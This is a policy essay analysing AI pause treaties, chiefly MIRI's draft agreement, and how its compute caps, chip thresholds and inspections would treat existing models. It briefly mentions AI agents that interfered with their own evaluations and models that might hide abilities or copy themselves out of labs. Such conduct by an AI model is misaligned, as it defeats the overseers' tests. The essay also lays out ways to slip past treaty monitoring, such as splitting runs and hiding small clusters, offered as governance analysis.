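The main advantage of a conditional treaty is that countries give up little by signing it. Companies and hospitals could go on using their models, and developers could go on training new ones until the institutes issued a warning. An unconditional pause would require sacrifices at once, even if human-level AI turned out to be far away. In *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an article for the South China Morning Post, Barten adds that under a conditional treaty neither Washington nor Beijing would have to restrain itself alone, and they would not have to agree on whether dangerous AI was two years away or ten.

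Safety researchers might also benefit from a later pause, because they would have stronger models to study. They would lose that benefit if the treaty required developers to delete those models, but letting anyone use the models would spread the danger.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress toward global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. This is a reason to agree on a trigger and a response beforehand, since governments negotiate badly in an emergency. But if states signed only after a crisis had begun, the model that caused it would already exist when the treaty took effect, and a pause in development would leave it running.

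The same problem can arise even if states sign early. Wagman argues that waiting until a model can replicate itself or evade human control would be a mistake, because by then it may be too late to intervene. MIRI objects in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nobody knows the point at which models become dangerous, so developers should stop well before it. A model might copy itself out of a laboratory during training or testing, or hide its abilities from auditors. The second danger is not just theoretical, as shown by the agents that tried to interfere with their own evaluation.

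Barten's proposals partly address this problem. Coming *too close* to loss of control triggers the halt, which is meant to begin before anyone has built an uncontrollable system. Audits during development would let institutes stop a training run partway through. Barten wants the rules ready in advance because he expects that a technical breakthrough could shorten the remaining path to human-level AI to a few months of training.

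How well this reply works depends on the safety margin. In the example above, the model's training compute grew by half between the second audit and the third. More frequent audits would reduce that jump, but they would not help if the tests missed a dangerous ability altogether. Wagman would add earlier warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or unusual increases in computing power. Some of these signs could be detected without first testing a dangerous model. But her remedy is again to slow or pause development, so finished models would still need a separate rule.

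A margin can also shrink after the pause begins. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and responsible scaling policies, points out that if someone stole and spread a model's weights, later post-training could make the model more dangerous.

Barten's view of the risks makes this gap more serious. Replying to a reader of his 2025 post, he argued that in a world with many human-level AIs, somebody would eventually misuse one or fail to control it. If attackers had the advantage over defenders, he thought, making one AI safe would not save anyone. He offered the treaty as a solution because it could prevent unsafe projects altogether. That works only if the treaty also stops other people from obtaining a model that has failed its audit.

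## MIRI's draft agreement: old models may run but not be retrained at scale

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would pause development of a model that failed an audit but would let people keep using it. MIRI's draft would also let people keep using finished models, but it explicitly bars retraining them at scale. Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would supervise AI training day to day.

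Article I forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This does not affect today's models, which the drafters do not consider dangerous in that sense. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). For training, Articles II and IV turn this into three limits:

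- Above 10²² FLOP, a training run needs approval and inspectors may monitor it.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, states must ban post-training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states must ban all training.

### The rule for older models

Article II(7) widens the usual meaning of post-training to include "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement" took effect. Suppose Meta continued pre-training Llama 3.1 405B on new text, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The run would be within the general limit, but because the model predates the agreement, it would count as post-training and use five times the compute allowed under the post-training cap.

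Without this rule, a developer with a huge model half trained when the agreement took effect could finish it in steps of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft does not define "created", but it would not help the developer to argue that a half-trained model had not been created yet, because the whole run would then count as new training and exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

No article says that people may keep using old models, but they may because nothing forbids it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explicitly says that people can keep using models created before the agreement, including those above 10²⁴ FLOP, and can post-train them up to the cap. The draft also has no rule against storing, hosting or publishing these models. A company that hosts a model on more than 16 H100-equivalents must keep its chips in a declared facility, but it still owns the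 chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that by the time the agreement takes effect, many old models will have public weights, so it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them", but states can still prevent large modifications. This is convincing for Llama, but not for GPT-4, which OpenAI may go on hosting even though it has never published the weights. The drafters seem to allow this because of the model's benefits. In the 2026 conference version, they describe the agreement as an attempt to preserve the safe use of existing models without the risks of further progress. It also helps to treat public and private models alike, because if states banned only private ones, companies could escape the ban by publishing their weights first.

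### How much retraining the cap allows

The cap is fixed at 10²³ FLOP, so it is a smaller share of the original training compute for larger models. It is about 3 percent for DeepSeek V3, 0.26 percent for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.02 percent for Grok 4.

Even 0.26 percent is enough to train Llama on about 41 billion tokens, at six operations per weight per token. That equals some 400,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a run at the cap would cost roughly $100,000. A much smaller run can be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama on ten million tokens, which can do this, takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and nobody would have to report it.

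If the agreement had taken effect just after DeepSeek finished V3, the company could probably not have made R1, V3's post-trained successor, in a single run. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, a difference of ten times the cap. Both figures are rounded, so the true difference could be a good deal smaller, but it was probably still above the cap of 10²³.

The cap has odd effects on smaller models. A developer who starts from scratch may use up to 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval, but one who starts from a small old model may add only 10²³ in one run. The wording also covers new models, and so could affect many permitted ones, although the commentary says the cap is meant for old models. A company that pre-trained a new model with 10²³ FLOP and post-trained it with 2 × 10²³ would break the rule, even though the total was less than a third of the general limit.

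MIRI explains its general limit of 10²⁴ but does not say how it arrived at the figure of 10²³. It says that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, and that the 10²⁴ limit is a gamble that more would be needed with the algorithms and data available before the agreement. MIRI also admits that the effects of post-training compute are uncertain, while those of pre-training are somewhat better understood.

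For old models, the gamble is instead that 10²³ FLOP of further training cannot make even the strongest existing model dangerous. That model may already have had hundreds of times more training than any new model could legally get. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years, when the largest model may have used 5 to 25 times as much compute as today's. The draft sets no limit before it takes effect, so companies would have a good reason to train the largest model they could before then.

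### Ten weeks on sixteen chips

States would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose this size partly because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be somewhat impractical for anyone trying to train an illegal model in secret. The same chips would need only 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At that rate they would reach 10²³ in about 73 days, though the drafters do not give this figure.

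In the table, the last column shows when they expect to have registered all clusters down to each size.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
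| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

A small team with sixteen chips could realistically reach the post-training cap in ten weeks and double it in five months, without an inspector ever visiting. The team would be breaking the law, since it must report any run above 10²² FLOP, but the chip limit would do little to stop it. Somewhat larger clusters might also escape notice for a while. Article V gives states 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but the appendix on locating chips allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100s. A hidden cluster of 90 H100s could reach the cap in 13 days.

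Memory is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 6.5 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, but sixteen H100s hold only 1.28 terabytes. The team could train only a small set of added weights, which restricts what it can change, or move data in and out of slower memory, which takes longer.

### Several runs under the cap

Article IV bans "any post-training run exceeding" the cap but has no rule for adding runs together. If a company post-trained Llama ten times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time, no single run would break the cap, but together they would total nine times the cap.

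The company would still need permission, because each run is above 10²² FLOP. The training could use only techniques on an approved list. The company would have to hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Either inspector could therefore stop the series after the first run, but the draft does not require them to consider earlier runs.

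Smaller runs avoid even this check, because Article IV(3) lets anyone train with less than 10²² FLOP "without oversight or approval". A laboratory with sixteen H100s could train the same model every week with just under that amount. After a year it would have used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the 10²³ cap, without reporting anything.

It is doubtful whether this would be lawful. A state could argue that fifty weekly runs on one model, each starting where the last one ended, are a single run, since Article II defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimizes a model's weights. The state could also cite Article I, which forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, and Article VIII, which restricts research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds. The laboratory could reply that Article V expressly forbids splitting up chip clusters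 to avoid the rules, and that Article IV would contain a similar ban on splitting up training runs if one had been intended.

The state would probably win in a case as blatant as this one. Harder cases would include a university that fine-tuned Llama every month for unrelated projects, or a company that started from a version someone else had already fine-tuned. Several teams could also train copies side by side and average the weights, and averaging may not count as training.

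Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. Other states could then respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military force, though any such action would have to be necessary and proportionate. States would be unlikely to attack a university for using 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but the university would still want to know how to count its compute.

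A better clause would cap the *total* post-training of a model since the agreement took effect, including training that others did on earlier versions. Developers would have to record where each version came from. This would be easy for a company's private model but difficult for an open-weight model with thousands of variants online.

### After training has finished

Under Article IV(2)(g), a state that discovers a run above the limits must report it and, if the run is still going, halt it. The run may resume only with the Coalition Technical Body's approval. The article does not mention the weights. If inspectors stopped a company's secret run at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would still have a working model, larger than DeepSeek-V3. No article forbids the company to run the model, sell it or put it online. If the run had already finished, the state would only have to report it.

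Under Article XI, the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, may require restrictions on AI activities. These could include an order to lock up or delete a model's weights, though the article explicitly mentions making a state give up hardware but not models. Both members would have to agree, so an American company that had broken the rules could keep its model if the United States objected to the order. An automatic duty to secure and then delete illegally trained weights would prevent this.

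Article XIII lets the Coalition Technical Body test only models that developers made through declared training or post-training within the limits. This leaves out old models that nobody has retrained. Officials could still download and test Llama, but they could not demand access to GPT-4 until OpenAI had put it through a declared post-training run.

In their commentary on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues recognize that old models might need testing because new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better on a critical test. But the article gives officials no power to check a private model for such improvements. If officials did find a problem, they would use the results to decide whether limits on training, chips and research need to change. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could immediately lower the post-training cap for thirty days, but people could still run a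 model that was already dangerous. The drafters acknowledge that preventing dangerous inference would require more invasive controls than theirs.

It is also unclear whether the draft restricts research on such prompting methods. Article VIII mentions improvements to methods for *training* general-purpose AI, and Article II does not count prompting among the methods used to create frontier models. But the commentary says that a research ban would need to cover better algorithms for inference. Under either reading, a company is not allowed to have an existing model do banned research.

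Only Article XV restricts deploying models because of their training compute, and it applies only to a state that is leaving the agreement. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the coalition certify that it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy" dangerous systems, including systems above the agreement's thresholds. Read literally, those systems include Llama 3.1 405B, which everyone in the remaining member states may keep using.

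The method in Article XV would not achieve this. The departing state must give up or disable its covered chip clusters, but a set of sixteen H100s can run Llama and is not a covered cluster. Even if the state complied fully, the coalition could still be unable to certify that nobody in the country could run the model. The drafters were probably thinking of much more dangerous systems. If so, they should delete the reference to thresholds or limit it to models trained after the agreement took effect.

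### Warships and warheads

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is lower than what developers have already used, so Scher and colleagues cite two earlier treaties that set limits below the existing maximum. The Washington Naval Treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large ships. The START treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each, so each had to phase out more than 4,000.

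These precedents show that powerful states sometimes accept limits below what they already have. But those states met the limits by destroying or retiring existing weapons, and the draft does not require anyone to do the same with existing models. A treaty closer to the naval one would list GPT-4 and Grok 4 by name and set a date for deleting them. The third precedent, the cap on underground nuclear tests, fits better because it left existing warheads alone.

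The difference matters for fairness between states. Naval powers that gave up ships could see their rivals do the same. MIRI's draft, like any cap on new training alone, would leave American companies ahead. Better algorithms would normally erode that lead, but Article VIII restricts research on them. If those restrictions worked, the existing lead could last as long as the agreement, though the United States would be stopped from extending it. Scher and colleagues, however, say their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

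There is good reason not to apply the naval treaty's scrapping rule to AI models, which, unlike battleships, can be copied overnight and hidden on a hard drive. The treaty's rule for ships that states could keep is a much closer precedent for the post-training cap. States could rebuild those ships only to protect them against air or submarine attack, and the changes could add no more than 3,000 tons to each ship, or 10 percent for a 30,000-ton battleship.

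That rule avoided two of the problems with MIRI's cap. It set a limit for each ship, so a navy could not add 3,000 tons every year, and it allowed only defensive improvements. MIRI's cap applies equally to a run that makes a model safer and one that makes it better at cyberattacks. However, Article IV(4) lets the Coalition Technical Body make exceptions for activities it considers safe, so it could approve larger runs that fix an old model's dangerous behavior, unless the United States or China vetoed the exception.

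### The book's draft and the later summary

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared online in September 2025 alongside Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same rule for old models, with the same cap and for the same reason, and differs mainly in who decides.

| | Book's draft, September 2025 | Full draft, November 2025 | MIRI's summary, May 2026 |
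|---|---|---|---|
| Training an old model | Counts as post-training | Counts as post-training | Not mentioned |
| Post-training cap | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Approval above 10²² FLOP | Automatic if the agency is silent for 30 days | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| List of approved techniques | None | Yes | Not mentioned |
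| Who can block a change to the limits | A majority of a 15-member council | The United States or China | The United States or China |

These changes affect how easily a developer could do several runs under the cap. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a company could report ten runs on Llama and start each one if it heard nothing within 30 days. The agency could ask for more time, but it would have to notice the pattern and act. In the November version, both inspectors must agree before each run can start, which also lets either country block the other's harmless projects.

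The book names eight chips as clearly safe, instead of sixteen. A limit of eight would double the time needed to reach the cap, to about 146 days. It would also make old models harder to run outside a declared facility. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on eight H100s, though a version compressed to one byte per weight does. Both drafts allow officials to lower the limit to eight later.

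MIRI's summary gives the three training limits but omits the definition that covers old models, so a reader would reasonably conclude that Meta could continue pre-training Llama with 5 × 10²³ FLOP if inspectors approved. The full text forbids this. The summary also describes Article XV as preventing a departing state from keeping the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and does not mention systems above the thresholds. This description is probably closer to what the drafters want, but a court would apply the treaty text.

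Other short descriptions also omit the rule for old models. In announcing the draft, the drafters write that the limits apply to "training runs for new AIs". The conference version, published in July 2026, discusses only the 10²² and 10²⁴ thresholds in its main text and leaves the articles to an appendix of the longer paper. There is no sign that MIRI has dropped the rule, but a government official who read only the shorter texts would not know it existed.

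### Objections from readers

When the drafters posted their work online, one reader thought the limit of sixteen chips was too strict and suggested allowing about 64. The largest known training run had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the reader calculated that sixteen H100s would need 1,981 years to repeat it. One of the drafters replied that the disagreement came mostly from the choice of threshold, since the agreement is meant to prevent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶. The drafter added that H100s train about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

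Old models are another reason for a low limit, because anyone can download a strong one and train it further instead of training a frontier model from scratch. With 64 H100s, a team could reach the post-training cap in about 18 days.

A second reader worried that if someone could build a superintelligence with a very small run of 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, no government could enforce a ban. The reader wanted a plan that did not depend on enforcing one. Such a small run seems unlikely to be enough for a model trained from scratch with current methods, but the concern is more serious for post-training, which starts from a model that is already very capable. MIRI's answer is to restrict research that might discover such a method, though one drafter admitted that the drafters did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

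Another commenter predicted political resistance, because the EU's threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's and California's is a hundred times higher. A drafter agreed that politics had probably determined those figures, and hoped that MIRI's analysis would help regulators think about safety. The comparison is a little misleading, since the EU and California use their thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, whereas MIRI's draft would ban training above its limit. Leaving old models in use should reduce public resistance, since people would keep the products they have, but it would do little to win over companies that want to build new models.

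The sharpest disagreement was about safety research. One critic argued that researchers make faster progress when they can study strong models and use them as assistants, so a ban on AI research would slow down work that might make AI safe. Someone else replied that researchers who needed more computing power could ask the governing body for it. The draft's exceptions would allow this, and researchers could also study any old model they had access to. But those models would stay roughly as they were, so researchers who wanted to test a safety method on a more capable model would need an exception to train one.

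The same critic had taken part in war games about agreements of this kind and said the agreements often broke down. A collapse of MIRI's agreement would free every country to start improving its old models. Article XV is meant to prevent this by taking away a departing state's chips, but it relies on that state to cooperate for a year.

Another reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and doubted that any superpower would accept them. A drafter replied that he had little confidence in those terms but that the incentives mattered more. Countries that joined would get chips to run existing models, and countries that stayed out would either get none or risk having other states disrupt their AI projects. Letting people use old models is therefore one reason for countries to join. This incentive is weakest for a country that has already downloaded the models and needs only a few small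 clusters to run them.

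## Whether limits on existing models could work, and whether doing without them is safe

MIRI's draft lets people run old models partly because Scher and colleagues think states could not stop them. They are probably right about models with published weights. States would have a better chance of restricting a model that only its developer holds. They could most easily restrict a service with millions of users, because it needs a great many chips. But even if limits on use are hard to enforce, going without them is safe only while no existing model is dangerous to run.

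### Recalling published weights

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Someone with a home internet connection of one gigabit per second can download them in an hour and a half and store them on a memory card the size of a fingernail. To enforce a ban on possession like the one in Miotti and Wasil's draft, states would have to find every card that holds a copy.

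Limits on existing models could quickly remove many of the copies in circulation. Governments could order Hugging Face and similar sites to take the files down, and cloud companies to delete their customers' copies. Most universities and businesses would also obey. The model would become harder to get, and nobody could openly sell a service built on it. However, someone who wants the model for a cyberattack is unlikely to delete it, and one copy is enough. Unlicensed copies of films have been illegal for decades and are still easy to find.

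Searching for hidden copies is also hard. Police usually recognize a known file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, and changing one weight out of 671 billion gives a different code. Fine-tuning or compressing the model changes many weights. Investigators would instead have to load each suspicious file and compare its weights or its answers with the original's. They could do this with a seized disk, but it would be impractical for every disk in a country.

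A state that had complied would struggle to prove it, because an inspector who watches a university delete its copy of Llama learns nothing about other copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking computing power instead, partly because stored data and algorithms take up little space.

### How good the downloadable models are

How much a recall would miss depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps were of similar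 size. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130.

Open models probably lag by more than three months. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

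All of these gaps are shorter than the time states usually need to agree on a treaty and bring it into force. If that took a year and the gap stayed the same, developers would have published models as capable as today's best public ones before any recall could begin. A government worried about existing models would therefore gain more by stopping new publication during the negotiations than by ordering a recall afterwards.

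### Models that only a few companies hold

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's weights, so the copies should be on its own servers, in backups and with its cloud providers. A treaty could order the company to delete them all. It could instead put the model in custody. OpenAI would encrypt the weights, and officials from several countries would each hold part of the key, so nobody could run the model unless they all agreed. Custody would keep the model available for safety research, and states could return it to OpenAI if the treaty ended.

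Neither method shows that no employee kept a copy. Baker and colleagues consider three other options that states could use with little preparation: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary spying. They warn that whistleblower programs work less well when few people share a secret or when those people are loyal. This is a serious weakness here, because a single engineer can copy a frontier model even though training one takes a large team.

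Better chips might eventually help. Baker and colleagues describe hardware that would keep weights encrypted and let only other approved chips decrypt them, so inspectors could know about every use. But this could not affect copies made beforehand, and they expect skilled attackers could break current versions. Scher and colleagues think chips secure enough for this kind of monitoring need another two to five years of development. Until then, a state that suspected a hidden copy could do more by watching the chips that might run it.

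### What Article VII lets inspectors do

Running a popular model can take more chips than its developer has. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The company planned to publish the weights soon afterwards. A state could not take back published weights, but it could see which large data centers were running them.

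Article VII of MIRI's draft would give inspectors access to every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The Coalition Technical Body would choose the exact methods, but the procedure would look roughly like this:

1. The operator declares what work the chips are doing.
2. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the site, while instruments measure power, heat and network traffic.
3. Officials repeat some of the declared work and check that they get the same results.
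4. If necessary, officials limit the speed of the chips, the number formats they use or the bandwidth between them (how much data they can exchange per second).
5. If officials still cannot rule out prohibited activity, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

Scher and colleagues compare this with American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident government inspectors. Military data centers could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

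The commentary on Article VII mentions running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of the chips, but the power-off rule could still take an old model offline. If OpenAI hosted GPT-4 in a data center where officials could not tell hosting from illegal training, the company would have to stop, even though the hosting was legal. How often this happened would depend on how good the checks were. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher calls the research on these checks early-stage.

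### Telling training from inference, and harmful use from harmless

Limits on bandwidth work because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. Commonly, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different text, and combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, one set of adjustments at two bytes per weight is about 810 gigabytes. Sending it takes more than four minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which MIRI's draft treats separate machines as one cluster. Meta's training run had roughly a million steps, so the transfers alone would take about eight years.

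Inference needs almost none of the traffic between groups of chips that large-scale training requires. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about five kilobytes of text, and groups of chips can serve different users without exchanging data. Inspectors could therefore slow the links between groups enough to make large-scale training impractical, and customers would hardly notice.

Better training methods would weaken this check. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of chips combine their adjustments only every 500 steps or so, which would cut the eight years of transfers to about six days. This is a good reason for MIRI's draft to restrict research on decentralized training. Post-training by reinforcement learning is another problem, because much of the work is inference. The model produces many answers and a program grades them before the weights change, so an inspector who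 saw only power use and network traffic might mistake the run for ordinary hosting.

Separating harmful from harmless inference is much harder. A company that asks a model to find security holes in its own software uses the chips in the same way as a criminal who asks about someone else's software. The difference is in the model's input and output, and sometimes only in what the user does next.

| Check | What it shows about training | What it shows about the purpose of inference |
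|---|---|---|
| Slow links between groups of chips | Makes large runs impractical | Nothing |
| Power, heat and network measurements | May reveal a pattern that does not fit the declared work | Almost nothing |
| Repeating declared work | Confirms whether the chips did what the operator declared | Something, if officials can examine prompts and answers |
| Switching the chips off | Stops it | Stops harmless use too |

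To find out what a model is being used for, officials would have to examine prompts, which may contain medical records or trade secrets. AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to build biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough this scanning is or whether it would still work with more capable models. Research on AI would be especially hard to spot, because a request to speed up matrix calculations could come from a weather service or from someone training a banned model.

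### Checking rules on deployment

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules about how companies deploy models, as well as how they train them. One of their examples is a halt on developing a model further or deploying it on a large scale while the risks are unmanageable. If a company kept hosting the forbidden model, the model would produce new outputs, which inspectors could look for.

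Inspectors must confirm four things: that the operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared work accounts for all the computing power in known data centers, and that nobody has a large hidden data center. If a company declares enough work to keep its chips 70 percent busy but the power meters suggest 95 percent, about a quarter of the computing power it used is unexplained. The company could be using it to host a forbidden model.

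Officials could protect secrets by running their tests on a small cluster that both sides had secured. The cluster would take in the company's weights and its customers' prompts, and output little more than a "pass" or "fail". This would answer part of the objection to reading prompts, though someone would still have to write a test that could detect harmful use.

The proposal covers thousands of chips working for several months, so it would not necessarily detect a frontier model running on a few. Power meters are too imprecise for that. A meter with a 2 percent margin of error could miss 200 chips in a data center of 10,000, enough for twelve groups of sixteen. Whistleblowers would not help much, because so few people need to know. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between them, might work at this scale. Many of these technologies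 do not exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a determined government.

### Hosting DeepSeek-V3 on sixteen chips

Under MIRI's draft, a company could host DeepSeek-V3 on sixteen H100s without being monitored, even though training V3 took three times as much compute as the draft allows for a new model. The draft's monitoring covers only clusters with *more* than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold V3's 671 gigabytes and leave about 600 for users' conversations.

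This could be a fairly large service. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating a token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. If the sixteen chips ran at a twentieth of their top speed, they could produce about 900,000 answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has three trillion parameters, which take up 3,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Even at half a byte each, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat, they would not fit on sixteen H100s. But MIRI's draft measures a cluster by its speed, and NVIDIA sells chips with more memory relative to their speed. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China under American export rules, has 96 gigabytes but less than a sixth of the H100's speed.

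| Cluster below MIRI's line | Total memory | DeepSeek-V3, 671 GB | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1,500 GB | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | Fits | Too large | Too large |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | Fits | Fits | Too large |
| 107 H20s | 10,272 GB | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Scher and colleagues based their limit on speed because it matters most for training, and they say memory matters less. For hosting, whether a model can run at all often depends on memory. A treaty would need a second limit, set in gigabytes of memory, to restrict hosting.

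Such a line could catch a cluster of 107 H20s, but it could not realistically prevent private use of V3. At half a byte per parameter, V3 fits on five H100s, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A limit on hosting would therefore shut down large public services, including those that hospitals use, while a small group of criminals with their own chips could still run the model. The limit would be more useful against dangers that require thousands of copies of a model working at once, which may include the automation of AI research.

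### What MIRI assumed in August 2025

MIRI's decision not to restrict the use of existing models depends on a judgment about how capable models were in August 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that these models did not obviously seem capable enough that just running them would substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They added that if someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, or could automate much of AI development, states would need controls on inference as well as training.

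AI development is on that list because better algorithms undermine a compute cap. If researchers used existing models to double the usual pace of algorithmic improvement, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold. MIRI's draft forbids using a model for banned research, but its Article VII was designed mainly to detect large training runs, and an inspector might not notice a model being used this way.

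### What changed in 2026

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the company wants the public to see how much of this work AI performs.

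Claude also improved at choosing the next step in research. In an internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choices with human researchers' at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 on a benchmark for reproducing research results, and had nearly reached the top score fifteen months later.

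The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, examining results from released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes their findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

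On this evidence, the assumption of August 2025 no longer holds for the best models. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), saying that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) says that developers must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight, but gives no date for it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in capabilities research also makes little sense unless finished models can speed up that work.

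The timing of open-weight releases makes this harder to dismiss. By Raschka's dates, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since 4 November, matches the level that public closed models reached around 1 September. That was just after the month in which Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research. The open-weight models that states cannot recall are therefore probably not far behind the ones doing this research, although a general index is an imperfect guide to research ability and Anthropic may have used stronger models internally.

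Existing models can also do harm without helping to build new ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks fall far short of the catastrophe that MIRI has in mind, but a limit on training would not prevent them.

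### Reasons to think the assumption still holds

Claude led 26 percent of the work, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models, but humans still supervised it, so it was not doing AI research alone. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR's estimate is compatible with that. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate is also very uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the overall acceleration, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. By the same simple calculation, 1.4 would mean AI makes the work only about 1.3 times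 as fast.

Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and real research is messier. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports giving six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Experts also disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when individual researchers work faster. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If Anthropic is right, even large productivity gains for programmers may do little to speed up overall progress.

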